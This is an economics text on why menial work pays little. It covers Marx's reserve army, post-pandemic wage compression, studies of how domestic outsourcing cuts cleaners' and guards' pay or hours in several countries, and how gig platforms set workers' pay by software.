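In Marx's account, firms expand and hire during a boom until job seekers become scarce and wages rise. Higher wages cut into profits and give employers a reason to buy machines that need fewer workers. Workers who lose their jobs to the machines join what Marx called the industrial reserve army, the pool of people without steady work. Those still employed know that others would take their jobs, so they accept lower pay and longer hours, and the longer hours reduce the number of people firms need to hire. Profits recover, firms expand and hire from the pool again, and the cycle repeats.

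Marx divided the pool of surplus workers into layers. Some were between factory jobs, and others were farm workers ready to move to town. A "stagnant" layer had irregular work with very long hours and very low pay. Menial workers would mostly belong to this layer. They hold down one another's wages and those of better-paid workers.

The standard objection to Marx's argument about the reserve army of the unemployed is that real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices, rose. Industry has kept mechanizing since Marx wrote, yet an hour's pay in industrial countries now buys several times as much as it did then. Machines destroyed some jobs, but they also created new ones and made goods cheaper. If the argument was that the reserve army would keep wages near subsistence, it was wrong.

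Marx's defenders reply that his claim was about workers' position relative to capital, since he wrote that their lot would worsen whether their pay was high or low. This version fits the bottom of the American labour market better. The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* tracks the 10th-percentile wage, which separates the lowest-paid tenth of workers from the rest. Adjusted for inflation, it was 16 percent lower in 1985 than in 1979, and still 1 percent lower in 2014. In 2025 it was $14.56 an hour, but it would have been $21.04 if it had grown as fast as productivity since 1979.

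A reserve army of unemployed workers would produce a gap between pay and productivity, but so would weaker unions or a minimum wage that lags behind prices. The timing of wage growth is more informative. In *The Chart that Explains Work in America*, Garcia and Glasner (2026) found that unemployment was above 5 percent in 324 of the 524 months since the end of 1982. Nearly all the broad growth in real wages came when unemployment had stayed low for at least three years. The median wage grew by 0.36 percent a year from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s, compared with 2.6 percent a year in the preceding boom.

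A large pool of job seekers does seem to hold wages down, but it is much less clear that machines create that pool. Unemployment fell in the late 1990s while American firms were rapidly buying computers, although on Marx's account those purchases should have put people out of work. The real wage at the 10th percentile also rose by about 11 percent between 1996 and 2000, according to the Economic Policy Institute's series.

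### The shortage of workers after the pandemic

In 2020 David Autor and a co-author predicted that low-paid Americans would face few jobs and stagnant wages after the pandemic. By 2021 employers were competing for staff and the lowest wages were rising fastest, which is why Autor, Dube and McGrew called the result unexpected.

The gap between the 90th-percentile wage and the 10th widened by 28.6 log points between 1979 and 2019. (For small changes, a log point is close to 1 percent.) It then narrowed by 8.6 log points in about three and a half years, undoing almost a third of the increase. Average pay in the lowest-paid third of occupations, which includes much food preparation, cleaning and personal care, rose by 10 percentage points relative to the best-paid third. Minimum wage laws can't explain much of this. Before the pandemic, the gap between low and middle wages had narrowed only in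 states with minimum wages above the federal level, but from 2021 it narrowed just as much in the other states.

All the theories predict that scarce workers will earn more, so higher pay at the bottom doesn't by itself show which theory is right. Autor and colleagues looked for changes that would follow only if employers had been using monopsony power. In a perfectly competitive market, people with the same skills earn the same everywhere, and a shortage raises all their wages together. If employers have monopsony power, a shortage brings more outside offers, which are most likely to tempt workers at low-paying firms. Workers would therefore leave the worst-paying firms, those who moved would gain most, and the pay of similar people would become more equal.

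Autor and colleagues estimate that pay rises from changing jobs account for all of the fall in wage inequality after 2019. Among people under 40 with no more than a high school education, the share who moved each month from the lower-paying half of industries to the higher-paying half rose from 0.84 to 1.00 percent, while moves the other way did not increase. About 65 percent of the fall in inequality was between people of similar age and education, compared with less than 40 percent in the four years before. Pay also rose faster at the bottom in states where workers were scarcer.

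The evidence that workers became more willing to quit over low pay is weaker. Across the whole workforce, the link between a person's wage and their chance of leaving their job didn't change at all. Among young people without a college education, a 1 percent lower wage was associated with a 0.32 percent higher chance of leaving before the pandemic and a 0.55 percent higher chance afterwards, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest increase was among young workers in the industries that paid least for their skills, but it was only borderline statistically significant.

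Smith's premium may account for part of the rise. Serving food or cleaning a ward became more dangerous in 2020, and for some time afterwards these workplaces were short of staff and had many angry customers. If some of the extra pay compensated for that, the workers were less well off than their wages suggest. But worse conditions wouldn't explain why the gains went to people who changed employers.

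The episode supports Mill's view, since disliked work paid more once there were too few people to do it and those doing it had other options. Those options may have improved for reasons other than vacancies. Autor and colleagues suspect that stimulus payments and unemployment benefits gave poor households enough money to wait for a better job, and that mass layoffs had broken people's ties to their old employers. They don't try to separate these causes from the shortage.

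### Did the gains last?

In *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, a post with data up to November 2025, Dube finds that low wages have kept most of their gains relative to middle and high wages, but that these gains have stopped growing. The narrowing is larger after adjusting for changes in workers' age, education and sex, so those changes don't explain it.

The 10th-percentile real wage fell by 0.3 percent in 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute, but was still 15 percent higher than in 2019. Someone earning that wage full time makes about $30,000 a year. O'Trakoun (2026), in *Rising Inequality at the Bottom*, finds that weekly earnings of the bottom tenth have grown more slowly than median earnings since 2023. The ratio of top to bottom earnings has stayed flat because growth at the top also slowed.

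Inflation somewhat reduced low-paid workers' gains relative to high-paid workers, because food, rent and energy take up more of a poor household's budget and their prices rose quickly. In Dube's *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*, the 10th-percentile wage gained 8.4 percentage points on the 90th between 2019 and 2024 if everyone faces the same inflation, and 7.1 points if each group faces its own. By 2025, these gains had shrunk to 6.2 and 4.8 points. The Economic Policy Institute's series implies a smaller decline in 2025, from 8.4 points to 7.6 if everyone faces the same inflation.

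The signs for 2026 are mixed. Pay rises for people who changed jobs reached 12.5 percent in July, the highest in three years, and most of those getting the larger rises were lower-paid hourly workers, according to CBS News' *How lower-paid workers are getting their biggest pay raise in years*. But Garcia and Glasner found that real wage growth across the workforce had turned negative over the past year despite low unemployment. In November the economy lost 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment edged down to 4.0 percent because people had left the labour force, as Gould points out in *A weakening labor market*. Low unemployment seems necessary for wages at the bottom to rise, but the past year suggests it isn't always enough.

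Low-paid workers have also built up little to fall back on. Irwin (2026), in *The surprising post-pandemic drop in income inequality*, reports Federal Reserve figures showing that poorer families' real incomes rose by 3 to 4 percent between 2021 and 2024. Yet the net worth of the bottom 40 percent of families fell slightly between 2022 and 2025. If savings did help people refuse bad jobs in 2021, many would find that harder in the next downturn.

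The pay gap between graduates and other workers may now be narrowing because graduates' pay is growing more slowly, which does not raise cleaners' pay. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) links roughly 28 percent of the fall in graduates' pay advantage since 2022 to slower wage growth in occupations exposed to AI, although the link is a correlation.

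## Does outsourcing a menial job lower its pay?

Outsourcing can lower a cleaner's pay even if the work stays the same, because firms pay different wages for the same work. Economists call the extra pay a worker gets at one firm, compared with another that hires similar people, a firm wage premium. Cleaners and guards at a high-paying firm usually get some of its premium, and they can lose it when the firm hands their work to a contractor.

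### Moving the cleaners to another payroll

Suppose a bank pays all its staff, from analysts to cleaners, 20 percent above the market rate. The market rate for cleaning is $15 an hour, so the bank's 30 cleaners earn $18. A contractor pays its cleaners $15 and charges clients $16.50, and the difference covers supervision, paperwork and profit. If each cleaner works 2,000 hours a year and all of them move to the contractor, they lose $6,000 each per year, or $180,000 in total. The bank saves $90,000 of that, and the other $90,000 goes to the contractor.

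The bank would save twice as much by cutting its own cleaners' pay to $15, but that is hard to do. A union agreement may set pay for the whole firm. Employees compare themselves with colleagues, and many would resent a firm that paid its analysts generously and its cleaners as little as it could. Some firms also choose to pay well because people who value their jobs work harder without close supervision. These pressures are much weaker once another firm employs the cleaners.

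A bank that already paid its cleaners $15 would lose money by hiring the contractor, unless the contractor could clean the building in fewer hours. So if firms outsource to avoid paying premiums, those that pay the largest premiums should outsource most, and their workers should lose the most pay. Outsourcing would explain why cleaners at a bank that paid $18 lost $3, but not why the market rate is $15.

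The economist David Weil named this general pattern the "fissured workplace" in his 2014 book *The Fissured Workplace*. A large firm keeps the work it considers its core business and leaves the rest to contractors, temp agencies and franchisees. The receptionist, the housekeeper and the night guard at one hotel may have three different employers. In testimony to Congress, Weil pointed out that every firm in the chain needs its own profit, so further down the chain margins get thinner, while labour usually makes up more of the costs. In the bank example, wages are $15 of the contractor's $16.50, so a rival that wants to offer a lower price has little else to cut.

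### American janitors and guards

*Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?* (Dube and Kaplan, 2010) uses a large American household survey from 1983 to 2000. The survey recorded each person's occupation and their employer's industry, so a janitor employed in the building services industry almost certainly worked for a contractor. Over the period, the share of janitors who worked for contractors rose from 16 to 22 percent, and the share of security guards who did so rose from 40 to 50 percent.

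Janitors employed directly earned $9.22 an hour on average, and those at contractors earned $7.89. For guards the figures were $10.84 and $8.50. Some of these gaps reflected differences in age, education, location, union membership and part-time work. After controlling for these, Dube and Kaplan estimated a contractor wage penalty of 4.5 log points for janitors and 20 for guards.

Contractors might still have hired workers who were less capable in ways the survey missed. To check, Dube and Kaplan looked at workers who moved between a contractor and direct employment between two interviews a year apart. The janitors' pay penalty was slightly larger, at about 7 log points. The guards' penalty fell to between 8 and 12 log points, so roughly half of their original gap seems to have come from differences between the workers themselves.

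Finance and manufacturing, which tend to pay well, bought a disproportionate share of contractors' services, and the industries that had paid janitors the highest premiums in the early 1980s later cut the most janitors from their own payrolls. This is evidence against the possibility that the contractors' clients were mostly low-paying firms that would have paid janitors badly anyway. The contractors' clerks earned about as much as clerks elsewhere, so the contractors didn't pay all their workers badly.

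Contractors didn't make up for lower wages with better benefits. About 49 percent of directly employed janitors had health insurance through their job, compared with 24 percent of those at contractors. The gap was only 5 percentage points among janitors who switched between the two types of employer, so much of the overall gap probably reflected differences between the workers themselves. Among guards who switched, it was still about 15 points.

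Dube and Kaplan then estimated what janitors and guards would have earned in 1983 if outsourcing had been as common as it was in 2000. Pay in the lower half of the range would hardly have changed, probably because the minimum wage left little room for cuts. Almost all the loss would have come in the middle and upper part, which suggests that outsourcing mainly brought the better-paid jobs down to ordinary pay.

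### The same canteen under a new employer

Comparing people who switch employers can't show whether they did the same job before and after. In 2005 the carmaker Daimler moved several of its canteens into a separate company, and most of the staff kept working in the same places for the new employer. Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2016), in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing*, searched German social security records from 1975 to 2009 for similar transfers.

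Goldschmidt and Schmieder looked for groups of at least ten people who left a workplace together and appeared the next year at the same catering, cleaning, security or logistics firm. The original workplace had to have at least 50 employees and stay open without shrinking by more than half. The group also had to be less than 30 percent of its staff, to exclude closures and break-ups. They found about 1,000 such transfers. They matched each outsourced worker with someone in the same occupation and industry who had similar past wages and time in the job but whose employer hadn't outsourced the work.

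The two groups' wages had moved together before the transfer. Afterwards, the outsourced workers' daily wages dropped slightly and then stayed almost flat while the other group's kept rising. After ten years the gap was about 10 percent, and about 15 percent among those who had stayed with the contractor. Most of the loss came from missed pay rises. For those who stayed, the average loss over the fourth to tenth years was 14 log points in security, 12 in cleaning, 11 in catering and 6 in logistics.

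To find out whether a lost premium was responsible, Goldschmidt and Schmieder split wages into parts:

ln(w) = α + ψ + other factors

Here ln(w) is the logarithm of the daily wage, α is the part of it that a worker carries from job to job, and ψ is the current employer's premium. The other factors include age and the year. Job changes make it possible to separate α from ψ. If workers typically gain 10 percent when they move from firm A to firm B, and lose 10 percent when they move the other way, B's premium is about 10 percent higher than A's.

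Menial workers shared in these premiums. An employer that paid its other staff 10 percent more than rivals paid its caterers, cleaners, guards and logistics workers about 8 percent more. After a transfer, the employer premium ψ fell by about 10 log points, almost exactly as much as wages fell in the long run. Larger employers, those with higher premiums and those covered by collective agreements were also more likely to outsource, as we would expect if avoiding premiums is a motive for outsourcing.

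Five years after the transfer, workers from the quarter of employers with the highest premiums had lost about 11 percent of their pay, and those from the quarter with the lowest had lost about 8 percent. The difference is in the predicted direction but smaller than expected, because workers with little premium to lose should have lost much less. Errors in estimating the premiums may have made the difference look smaller, or contractors may also have saved on pay in other ways.

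Outsourcing became common enough in Germany to affect the overall wage structure. In 1975, 82 percent of large retail workplaces had at least one cleaner on the payroll, but by 2009 only about 20 percent did. Goldschmidt and Schmieder calculated how unequal wages would have been in 2008 if cleaners, guards and logistics workers had still been spread across high-premium and low-premium employers as they were in 1985. They concluded that outsourcing accounted for about 9 percent of the rise in wage inequality among full-time men in West Germany. That is a large share for so few occupations, but the estimate assumes that high-premium employers would otherwise have kept paying these workers well, when they might have found another way to cut their pay.

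### Fewer hours in France

The German records contain daily wages but no hours. Outsourced workers were as likely as others to be full-time and worked as many days, so Goldschmidt and Schmieder inferred that their hourly pay had fallen. French payroll records do contain hours, and they show a different pattern.

Godechot and Lojkine (2026), in *Cutting hours through outsourcing*, applied much the same method to France. They found 764 transfers between 2005 and 2019, covering 4,558 workers in catering, cleaning and security. Private hospitals had employed 39 percent of these workers. Two years after the transfer, the outsourced workers' yearly earnings were about 10 log points lower than those of similar workers, and after six years, 13 log points lower.

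Hourly pay explained very little of this. It fell by at most 2 log points, and in most years the difference could have been due to chance. The workers lost money because they worked 1 to 1.5 fewer hours a week and 3 to 10 fewer days a year. People who stayed with the contractor lost less at first, but from the fourth year their earnings were also about 10 log points lower.

The average combines a substantial fall in hourly pay for cleaners with a rise of 2 to 3 log points for catering workers that lasted a few years. Women lost more than men, and immigrants lost the most, with earnings down by 17 to 19 log points in several of the later years. Women also became less likely to have any job, by 3 percentage points after two years and 9 after six, whereas Godechot and Lojkine found no such effect for men.

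For someone on low pay, hours can matter more than the hourly rate. Godechot and Lojkine interviewed a cleaner they call Malika, a single mother of three who works 22 hours a week for two employers and earns €1,000 to €1,200 a month. A rise of about 10 percent in her hourly wage made little difference to her. In months when she is offered extra seven-hour Sunday shifts, she earns €1,500.

The contrast with Germany has two plausible explanations. First, some of the German loss may have come from cuts in hours too small to show up in the records as a move from full-time to part-time work. Second, the rules differed. Germany had no national minimum wage in those years, and many firms could avoid an industry's high pay scale by moving workers into another industry. French law preserves a worker's wage and hours when an activity passes to a new employer, although wages have proved easier to protect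 than hours.

### How a tender takes hours away

Clients of French cleaning, catering and security firms regularly put their contracts out to tender. Suppose a university pays for 300 hours of cleaning a week, done by ten cleaners working 30 hours each. When the contract ends, a rival offers to clean the same rooms in 255 hours at the same hourly price. Its bid is 15 percent lower, and it wins. Under the industry's collective agreement, the new contractor must take on the ten cleaners, so it now employs people for 300 hours a week but has sold only 255.

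The contractor can't simply shorten their hours, but many employment contracts have a mobility clause, which lets the employer send a worker to any site within a large area. An employer may be able to dismiss someone who refuses. A cleaner whose last two hours each day are moved to the other side of the city may prefer to give them up. Others leave, and the contractor doesn't replace them. Some workers don't know their rights, and few belong to a union that could enforce them.

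Several of Godechot and Lojkine's interviewees had seen this happen. Thérèse, a catering assistant, worked at a clinic that outsourced its cleaning and catering. The new employer used the mobility clause to move her to a site much further from home and dismissed some of her colleagues. She estimated that the team shrank from ten people to six. A manager at another catering firm said a competitor had offered to run a site with the equivalent of 2.2 full-time staff, where his own firm would have proposed at least 2.6.

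An unchanged hourly wage can hide a pay cut if cleaners get fewer hours to clean the same rooms. A cleaner who earns €12 an hour and cleans ten rooms in five hours gets €6 a room. If she has to clean them in four hours, she gets €4.80. Nadia, a cleaning supervisor and union organiser, said that cleaning an office properly takes at least 20 minutes, but the schedule allows five or six.

In the contractors' defence, Henri, who works in personnel at a cleaning company, argued that hospitals neglect their own cleaners, who become more efficient once a specialist firm trains and supervises them. Where that is true, some of the lost hours were unnecessary. Godechot and Lojkine found more evidence of harder work and dirtier buildings than of greater efficiency. But they spoke to only about ten people, all reached through personal contacts, and the payroll records don't show how many hours a contractor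 sold at each site. The earnings loss is therefore better established than this explanation of it.

Price doesn't always decide which contractor a company uses. The French branch of a technology company had kept the same cleaning contractor for five years. Few of the cleaners had left, and the branch had recently enlarged the team. The company was growing, and its engineers cared about clean offices and good food.

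### Workers who don't move with the job

Studies of transfers follow the same person, usually in the same workplace, so differences in skill can't easily explain the loss. But few firms outsource this way. Goldschmidt and Schmieder believe that most lay off their cleaners and bring in a contractor with its own staff. The cleaners who lose their jobs never enter the sample. The French sample also leaves out anyone who had left the contractor by the end of the year after the transfer began. Both omissions probably hide some of the worst losses. On the other hand, large firms that pay well may be overrepresented, and their workers had more pay to lose.

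Goldschmidt and Schmieder therefore repeated Dube and Kaplan's method with German workers who switched between contractors and direct employment for any reason. Contractors paid about 9 percent less on average, with gaps of 17 percent for cleaners, 12 percent for guards and 3 percent for catering and logistics workers. This average is similar to the one for the transfers, which makes it less likely that the transfers were unrepresentative.

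Neither method measures what outsourcing does to pay across the whole labour market. A committee at Harvard University reported in 2001 that competition from contractors had put pressure on the university's unions to accept wages closer to the contractors' rates. If the threat of outsourcing holds down the pay of people who keep their jobs, they make a poor comparison group, and the studies understate how much outsourcing lowers pay. But cheaper services may lead clients to buy more of them, which would create jobs for people without work.

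In Brazil, contractors appear to offer new cleaners and guards more job security than direct employers do, but lower pay. *Domestic Outsourcing and Employment Security* (Guo, Li and Wong, 2022) studied records of cleaners and guards in full-time formal jobs, meaning jobs registered with the government, between 2003 and 2010. Cleaners earned 11 log points (about 10 percent) less at contractors than when other firms employed them directly, and guards earned only 1.3 log points less. But during the first three or four years in a job, contractors' cleaners were less likely to be laid off and drop out of formal work. For guards this advantage lasted about six years, and in the first year directly employed guards were roughly 50 percent more likely than contractors' guards to be laid off and drop out.

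This is probably because a contractor with many clients can move a guard to another building when one client cuts back. The advantage was larger in cities where unemployment fluctuated more, which supports this explanation. So the power to reassign workers, which French contractors use to reduce hours, can also save jobs. Differences between the workers also help reconcile the two findings. The French workers had settled jobs and lost them to outsourcing, whereas many of the Brazilian workers were newly hired, and about half of all jobs held by directly employed cleaners in Brazil ended within a year.

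Guo and colleagues also estimated earnings over six years from the start of a job. Based on wage differences alone, a cleaner at a contractor could expect 88.5 percent of what a directly employed cleaner earned. Including layoffs and later recovery raised the figure to 94 percent, and adding moves to other jobs raised it to about 101 percent. The last increase is weak evidence in favour of outsourcing, because it partly reflects people leaving contractors for better pay elsewhere. The estimates also rely on assumed earnings for people who left formal work, and because they cover only full-time jobs, they can't capture a loss of hours like the one in France.

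Better-paid workers may gain from outsourcing. *Skill-biased wage effects of domestic outsourcing* (Gürer and Taymaz, 2026) tracked transfers in Türkiye between 2012 and 2022, using sales records to confirm that the old employer had become a customer of the new one. Low-skilled workers' wages fell after outsourcing, but high-skilled workers' wages rose. This is consistent with the premium mechanism, because a worker loses only if the new employer pays a smaller premium than the old one. A programmer who moves from a factory to a software company may well get a larger premium. Aytun, Gürer and Taymaz studied the reverse move in *Worker- and Firm-Level Effects of an Outsourcing Ban*. They found that after the Turkish government banned public bodies from outsourcing services in 2017, low-paid workers who moved into public employment got higher wages and more secure jobs.

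Some of the money a firm saves by outsourcing may go to the employees it keeps. *The Effect of Outsourcing on Remaining Workers, Rent Distribution, and Inequality* (Deibler, 2021) examined 260 cases in which German firms eliminated at least three quarters of their jobs in one occupation. Five years later, the remaining employees earned about 6 percent more than similar people at other firms. Those in the lower-paid half of the firm gained most.

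The gains appeared only where a collective agreement covered the firm. Elsewhere, the remaining workers' pay fell by 3 percent in the short term and then recovered. Deibler infers that German firms offer the workers who stay a share of the savings because staff representatives can make outsourcing difficult. If this is right, a union strong enough to win good pay for cleaners may still accept the outsourcing of their jobs in return for a rise for everyone else. Pay became more equal within the outsourcing firms, because many of the lowest-paid workers were no longer on the payroll, but less equal across the workforce as a whole.

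## Does technology itself cause the outsourcing?

A firm that wants to hand its cleaning to a contractor has to find one, agree a price and check that the rooms are clean. Phones and computers have made all of this easier, which may be part of the reason outsourcing has spread.

### Why firms employ anyone

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms employ people when they could buy each task from whoever offered the best price. He answered that buying has its own costs. The buyer has to find out the going price and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. Firms also struggle to specify months in advance exactly what work they will need. An employment contract replaces these bargains with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions, within limits, for a wage. A firm grows until organising one more task itself would cost as much as buying it.

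Suppose a pizzeria delivers 20 orders in an evening, and its employed rider costs £60, or £3 a delivery. A freelance courier who works for several restaurants would make each trip for £2.50, but finding one who is free, agreeing the price and checking that the pizza arrived takes £2 worth of staff time. The total is £4.50 a delivery, so the pizzeria is better off with its own rider. Then an app starts matching each order with the nearest free courier, sending the address and tracking the trip. If this cuts the £2 to 20p, a freelance delivery costs £2.70, less than the rider's £3, and the rider loses the job.

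Software could also keep the work in-house. If the pizzeria used similar software to plan its own rider's routes, and the rider could then make 24 deliveries in an evening, each delivery would cost £2.50 and the pizzeria would keep the rider. Coase pointed out that the telephone could make firms larger or smaller, depending on whether it did more to cut the cost of managing or the cost of buying. His theory therefore can't settle whether communications technology leads to outsourcing.

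### Broadband comes to French towns

*Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing* (Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues, 2025) studies what happened when broadband reached France. A working paper of the same title (Bergeaud, Mazet-Sonilhac and colleagues, 2021) gives the full figures. Broadband ran over existing copper telephone lines, but France Télécom first had to upgrade each local exchange, which took from 1999 to 2007, so some towns had fast internet years before others.

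France Télécom gave priority to places with many people rather than choosing towns at random, but it paid little attention to their economic prospects. Bergeaud and colleagues therefore compared towns that had broadband with towns still waiting for it, matching them by population density within the same département (roughly a county). Before broadband arrived, outsourcing had followed similar trends in the earlier and later towns. Past changes in a town's industries also barely predicted when it would get broadband. Both checks suggest that outsourcing in the later towns indicates what would have happened in the earlier ones without broadband.

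Five years after broadband arrived, firms' spending on outsourcing had risen by about 9 percent relative to their wage bills. At workplaces that already existed, the rise was only about 3 percent, which could be chance, so part of the change probably came from new firms that outsourced from the start. Before broadband, contractors in the average town employed 18 percent of cleaners, guards, drivers and logistics workers, and that share rose by about 2 percentage points afterwards. For IT specialists and consultants, the share started at 6.5 percent and rose by about 1 point.

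Broadband also narrowed the range of occupations that workplaces employed. Bergeaud and colleagues measured this by squaring each occupation's share of the wage bill and adding the squares. A factory that spends 80 percent of its wages on machinists, 10 percent on cleaners and 10 percent on drivers scores 0.66, and one that employs only machinists scores 1. The average in French towns was about 0.38, and broadband raised it by only 0.006.

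Why would faster internet lead a factory to outsource cleaners, who hardly use it? In the study's model, broadband makes a firm more productive, so it grows and needs more of every kind of work. The firm then divides each occupation between its own staff and contractors according to

s = λ × n^(1 + ρσ)

Here n is the number of the firm's own workers in the occupation and s is the number it hires through contractors. λ reflects the relative cost and productivity of the two groups, and σ measures how easily one group can replace the other. ρ measures how much the firm has to raise wages to recruit more people. It is the inverse of the labour supply elasticity e, so if e is 4, ρ is 0.25.

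If contractors' cleaners are close substitutes for the firm's own, σ might be 4. The exponent is then 2, so a firm that doubles its own cleaning staff uses four times as many cleaners from contractors. If the work is harder to hand over and σ is 1, a firm that doubles its own staff uses only about 2.4 times as many contract workers. But if the firm could hire any number of people at the same wage, ρ would be 0 and growth wouldn't change the mix. In this model, higher productivity leads to outsourcing only because a growing firm has to pay its own staff more, while the contractor's price stays the same. Broadband may also have made contractors easier to deal with, as Coase's theory suggests, but the study doesn't separate the two effects.

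Broadband explains only a small part of the growth in outsourcing. Across France, the share of cleaners, guards, drivers and logistics workers employed by specialist contractors rose from 30 percent in 1997 to 53 percent in 2007. Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that without broadband the 2007 figure would have been 6.6 percent lower, or about 49.5 percent, so broadband would account for 3.5 of the 23 percentage points. This calculation is rough because it ignores any effect that connected towns had on others, but the timing also suggests other causes. Outsourcing spending rose fastest between 1997 and 2000, when at most a quarter of workers were in connected towns, and then levelled off. Other technologies, such as computers, may have contributed.

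Low-skilled workers who moved to a contractor earned about 4 percent less an hour just after the move and 2 percent less after five years, whereas IT specialists and consultants eventually gained about 4 percent. The specialists' and consultants' skills were in demand as firms went online, so many probably moved for a better offer. Bergeaud and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because people partly choose when to change jobs. This choice may also explain why the low-skilled workers lost less than the German workers whose employers transferred them as a group.

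### Buying one ride at a time

A cleaning contractor might sell a year's cleaning of a whole building, while ride and delivery platforms sell single trips, which they buy from drivers and couriers they usually treat as self-employed. In 2021 Uber had 26,900 employees and about 5 million drivers, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), a report on seven American platform companies.

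Coase thought the advantage of employing people was that the employer could decide later what they should do. A platform can buy each task separately and still direct much of the work by using software to give instructions and check results. Similar methods work for small online tasks such as labelling images.

When a customer orders a ride, Uber's software chooses a driver partly by location and partly by how likely the driver is to accept, which it estimates from past behaviour. It calculates the fee from the expected time and distance, demand at the destination and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber's American drivers can see the fee before they decide but can't negotiate it.

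Afterwards the customer rates the worker, and the rating can affect the next offer. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, averages a worker's last fifty ratings and offers the best-paid orders to those with the highest scores. A Shipt worker in Michigan told Human Rights Watch that after two ratings of four out of five, her Sunday earnings fell from a typical $200 to less than $150. DoorDash, which delivers meals, has tested giving first choice of the best-paid orders to couriers who have made at least 100 deliveries in the past month, have a customer rating of at least 4.7 and accept at least 70 percent of offers. A courier who turns down badly paid orders may therefore stop getting the good ones.

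The company can also end the relationship by closing the worker's account, which platforms call deactivation. Of 127 platform workers in Texas who answered a Human Rights Watch survey, 40 had lost access at least once, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them. Shipt told one worker that more than a tenth of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed that one of her more than 60 deliveries that month was late. She took the course, but Shipt deactivated her for not completing it, and she had to repeat it twice to get her account back.

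### Who pays for waiting?

If the pizzeria gets only ten orders on a wet Tuesday, its own rider still costs £60, or £6 a delivery. Using couriers who earn £2.50 a trip costs it £25, plus the app's charge. The couriers then lose income on the quiet evening, because they wait outside unpaid between orders. They also pay for the bicycle or car, fuel, insurance and phone.

A Houston worker for the grocery platform Instacart recorded over 1,500 orders in a spreadsheet. She made $25.84 for each hour she spent shopping and delivering, but $14.89 an hour once she counted the time she spent waiting. After expenses and self-employment taxes, she kept about $8.39 an hour.

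Human Rights Watch compared its Texas survey with other American studies, all of which count tips:

| Workers | Year of data | Hourly pay before costs | Hourly pay after costs | Minimum wage for employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food couriers, New York City | 2022 | $14.18 | $11.12 | $15.00 |
| Ride drivers, Chicago | 2021 | $27.02 | $12.72 | $15.00 |
| Ride drivers, Minnesota | 2022 | $30.27 | $14.48 | $10.85 |
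| Ride and delivery workers, Texas | 2023 | $16.90 | $5.12 | $7.25 |

The Human Rights Watch figure in the last row needs the most caution, because its 127 respondents were not a representative sample and nobody checked the earnings they reported. Human Rights Watch also subtracted the value of benefits that an employer might provide, including voluntary ones. Many minimum-wage employees get few voluntary benefits, so subtracting these exaggerates the gap between them and platform workers. The New York and Minnesota studies deducted only working expenses, and the Chicago study also deducted payroll taxes. Minnesota's drivers earned more than the state minimum, though less than the $15.57 that applied in the city. Costs take a large part of what platforms pay, but the evidence doesn't show that all platform workers earn less than the minimum wage.

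### What changed when Uber varied its cut

The best recent evidence on pay set by software comes from Britain. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers, who had used data protection law to get their records from Uber. Until 2023, Uber paid drivers by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25 percent. It then introduced dynamic pricing, in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's fee separately for each trip.

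In the year before the change, drivers earned £22.20 for each hour they were available for work, adjusted for inflation and before vehicle costs. In the year after, they earned £19.06, a fall of 14 percent. Uber pays only for time spent driving to or carrying passengers, and earnings for that time fell by 3 percent, from £37.01 to £35.91 an hour. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits. By these figures, drivers were earning money for about 60 percent of the time they were available before the change and 53 percent after it.

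Drivers who met the researchers blamed the waits on an influx of new drivers, and one pointed out that it costs Uber nothing to have all of them on the road at once. Binns and colleagues can't say how much of the fall in pay came from dynamic pricing, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. Their volunteers may also have been unusually unhappy with Uber. Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

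Uber had said that its average cut was stable, and the mean did stay at 25 percent in the records. But the median rose to 29 percent, and Uber took a larger percentage of higher fares. If it kept £1 of a £10 fare and £12 of a £30 fare, its cuts of 10 and 40 percent would average 25 percent, but it would have kept £13 of £40, or 32.5 percent. In the records, what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24.

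### Different pay for the same delivery

Software can also offer different workers different amounts for the same job. In Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* (2026), a courier in Edinburgh said that when he turned down an order for £3, the rider next to him might get it for £3.50 or £4.

Suppose three riders would accept £3, £3.50 and £4 for identical deliveries. A platform that has to offer everyone the same rate must pay each rider £4 to get all three, which comes to £12. If it can predict each rider's lowest acceptable price, it can pay £10.50 in total, and the two riders with the least choice lose the difference. An ordinary employer with monopsony power can't easily do this, because it usually pays everyone the same rate.

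The Edinburgh story doesn't prove that a platform does this, because raising the price of an order after someone refuses it works like an auction and requires no information about the individual rider. The British Uber records are more suggestive. Of 114 drivers with data for a full year before and after the change, 93 earned less an hour afterwards and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. The difference had no clear link to experience or hours worked. Drivers who did better tended to accept more of the trips they were offered, but the difference in acceptance was small. A platform that learned who would work for less could produce this pattern, but so could differences in where people drove. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) reports that, in India, one interviewee said experienced workers often complained that newcomers got more orders and better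 pay. A platform might do this just to keep new recruits, and one interviewee's account can't show how common it is.

### What flexibility is worth

Workers have reasons to accept these terms. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 49 percent of current or recent American platform workers cited controlling their own schedule as a major reason for doing the work, and 35 percent cited being their own boss. Lyft told Human Rights Watch that, unlike nine-to-five jobs, its work fits around unpredictable commitments. A parent can stop when the school calls, and a student can work only in the holidays. For 69 percent of the workers in the Pew survey, the platform was not their main job, and a low hourly rate may matter less to someone who can choose not to work.

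People who depend on the income have less freedom. They can log off whenever they like, but they can't count on getting decent fares while they work. One driver in Houston said he could make $20 in one hour and $2 in another. He often stayed out until four or five in the morning to earn another $50 or $60.

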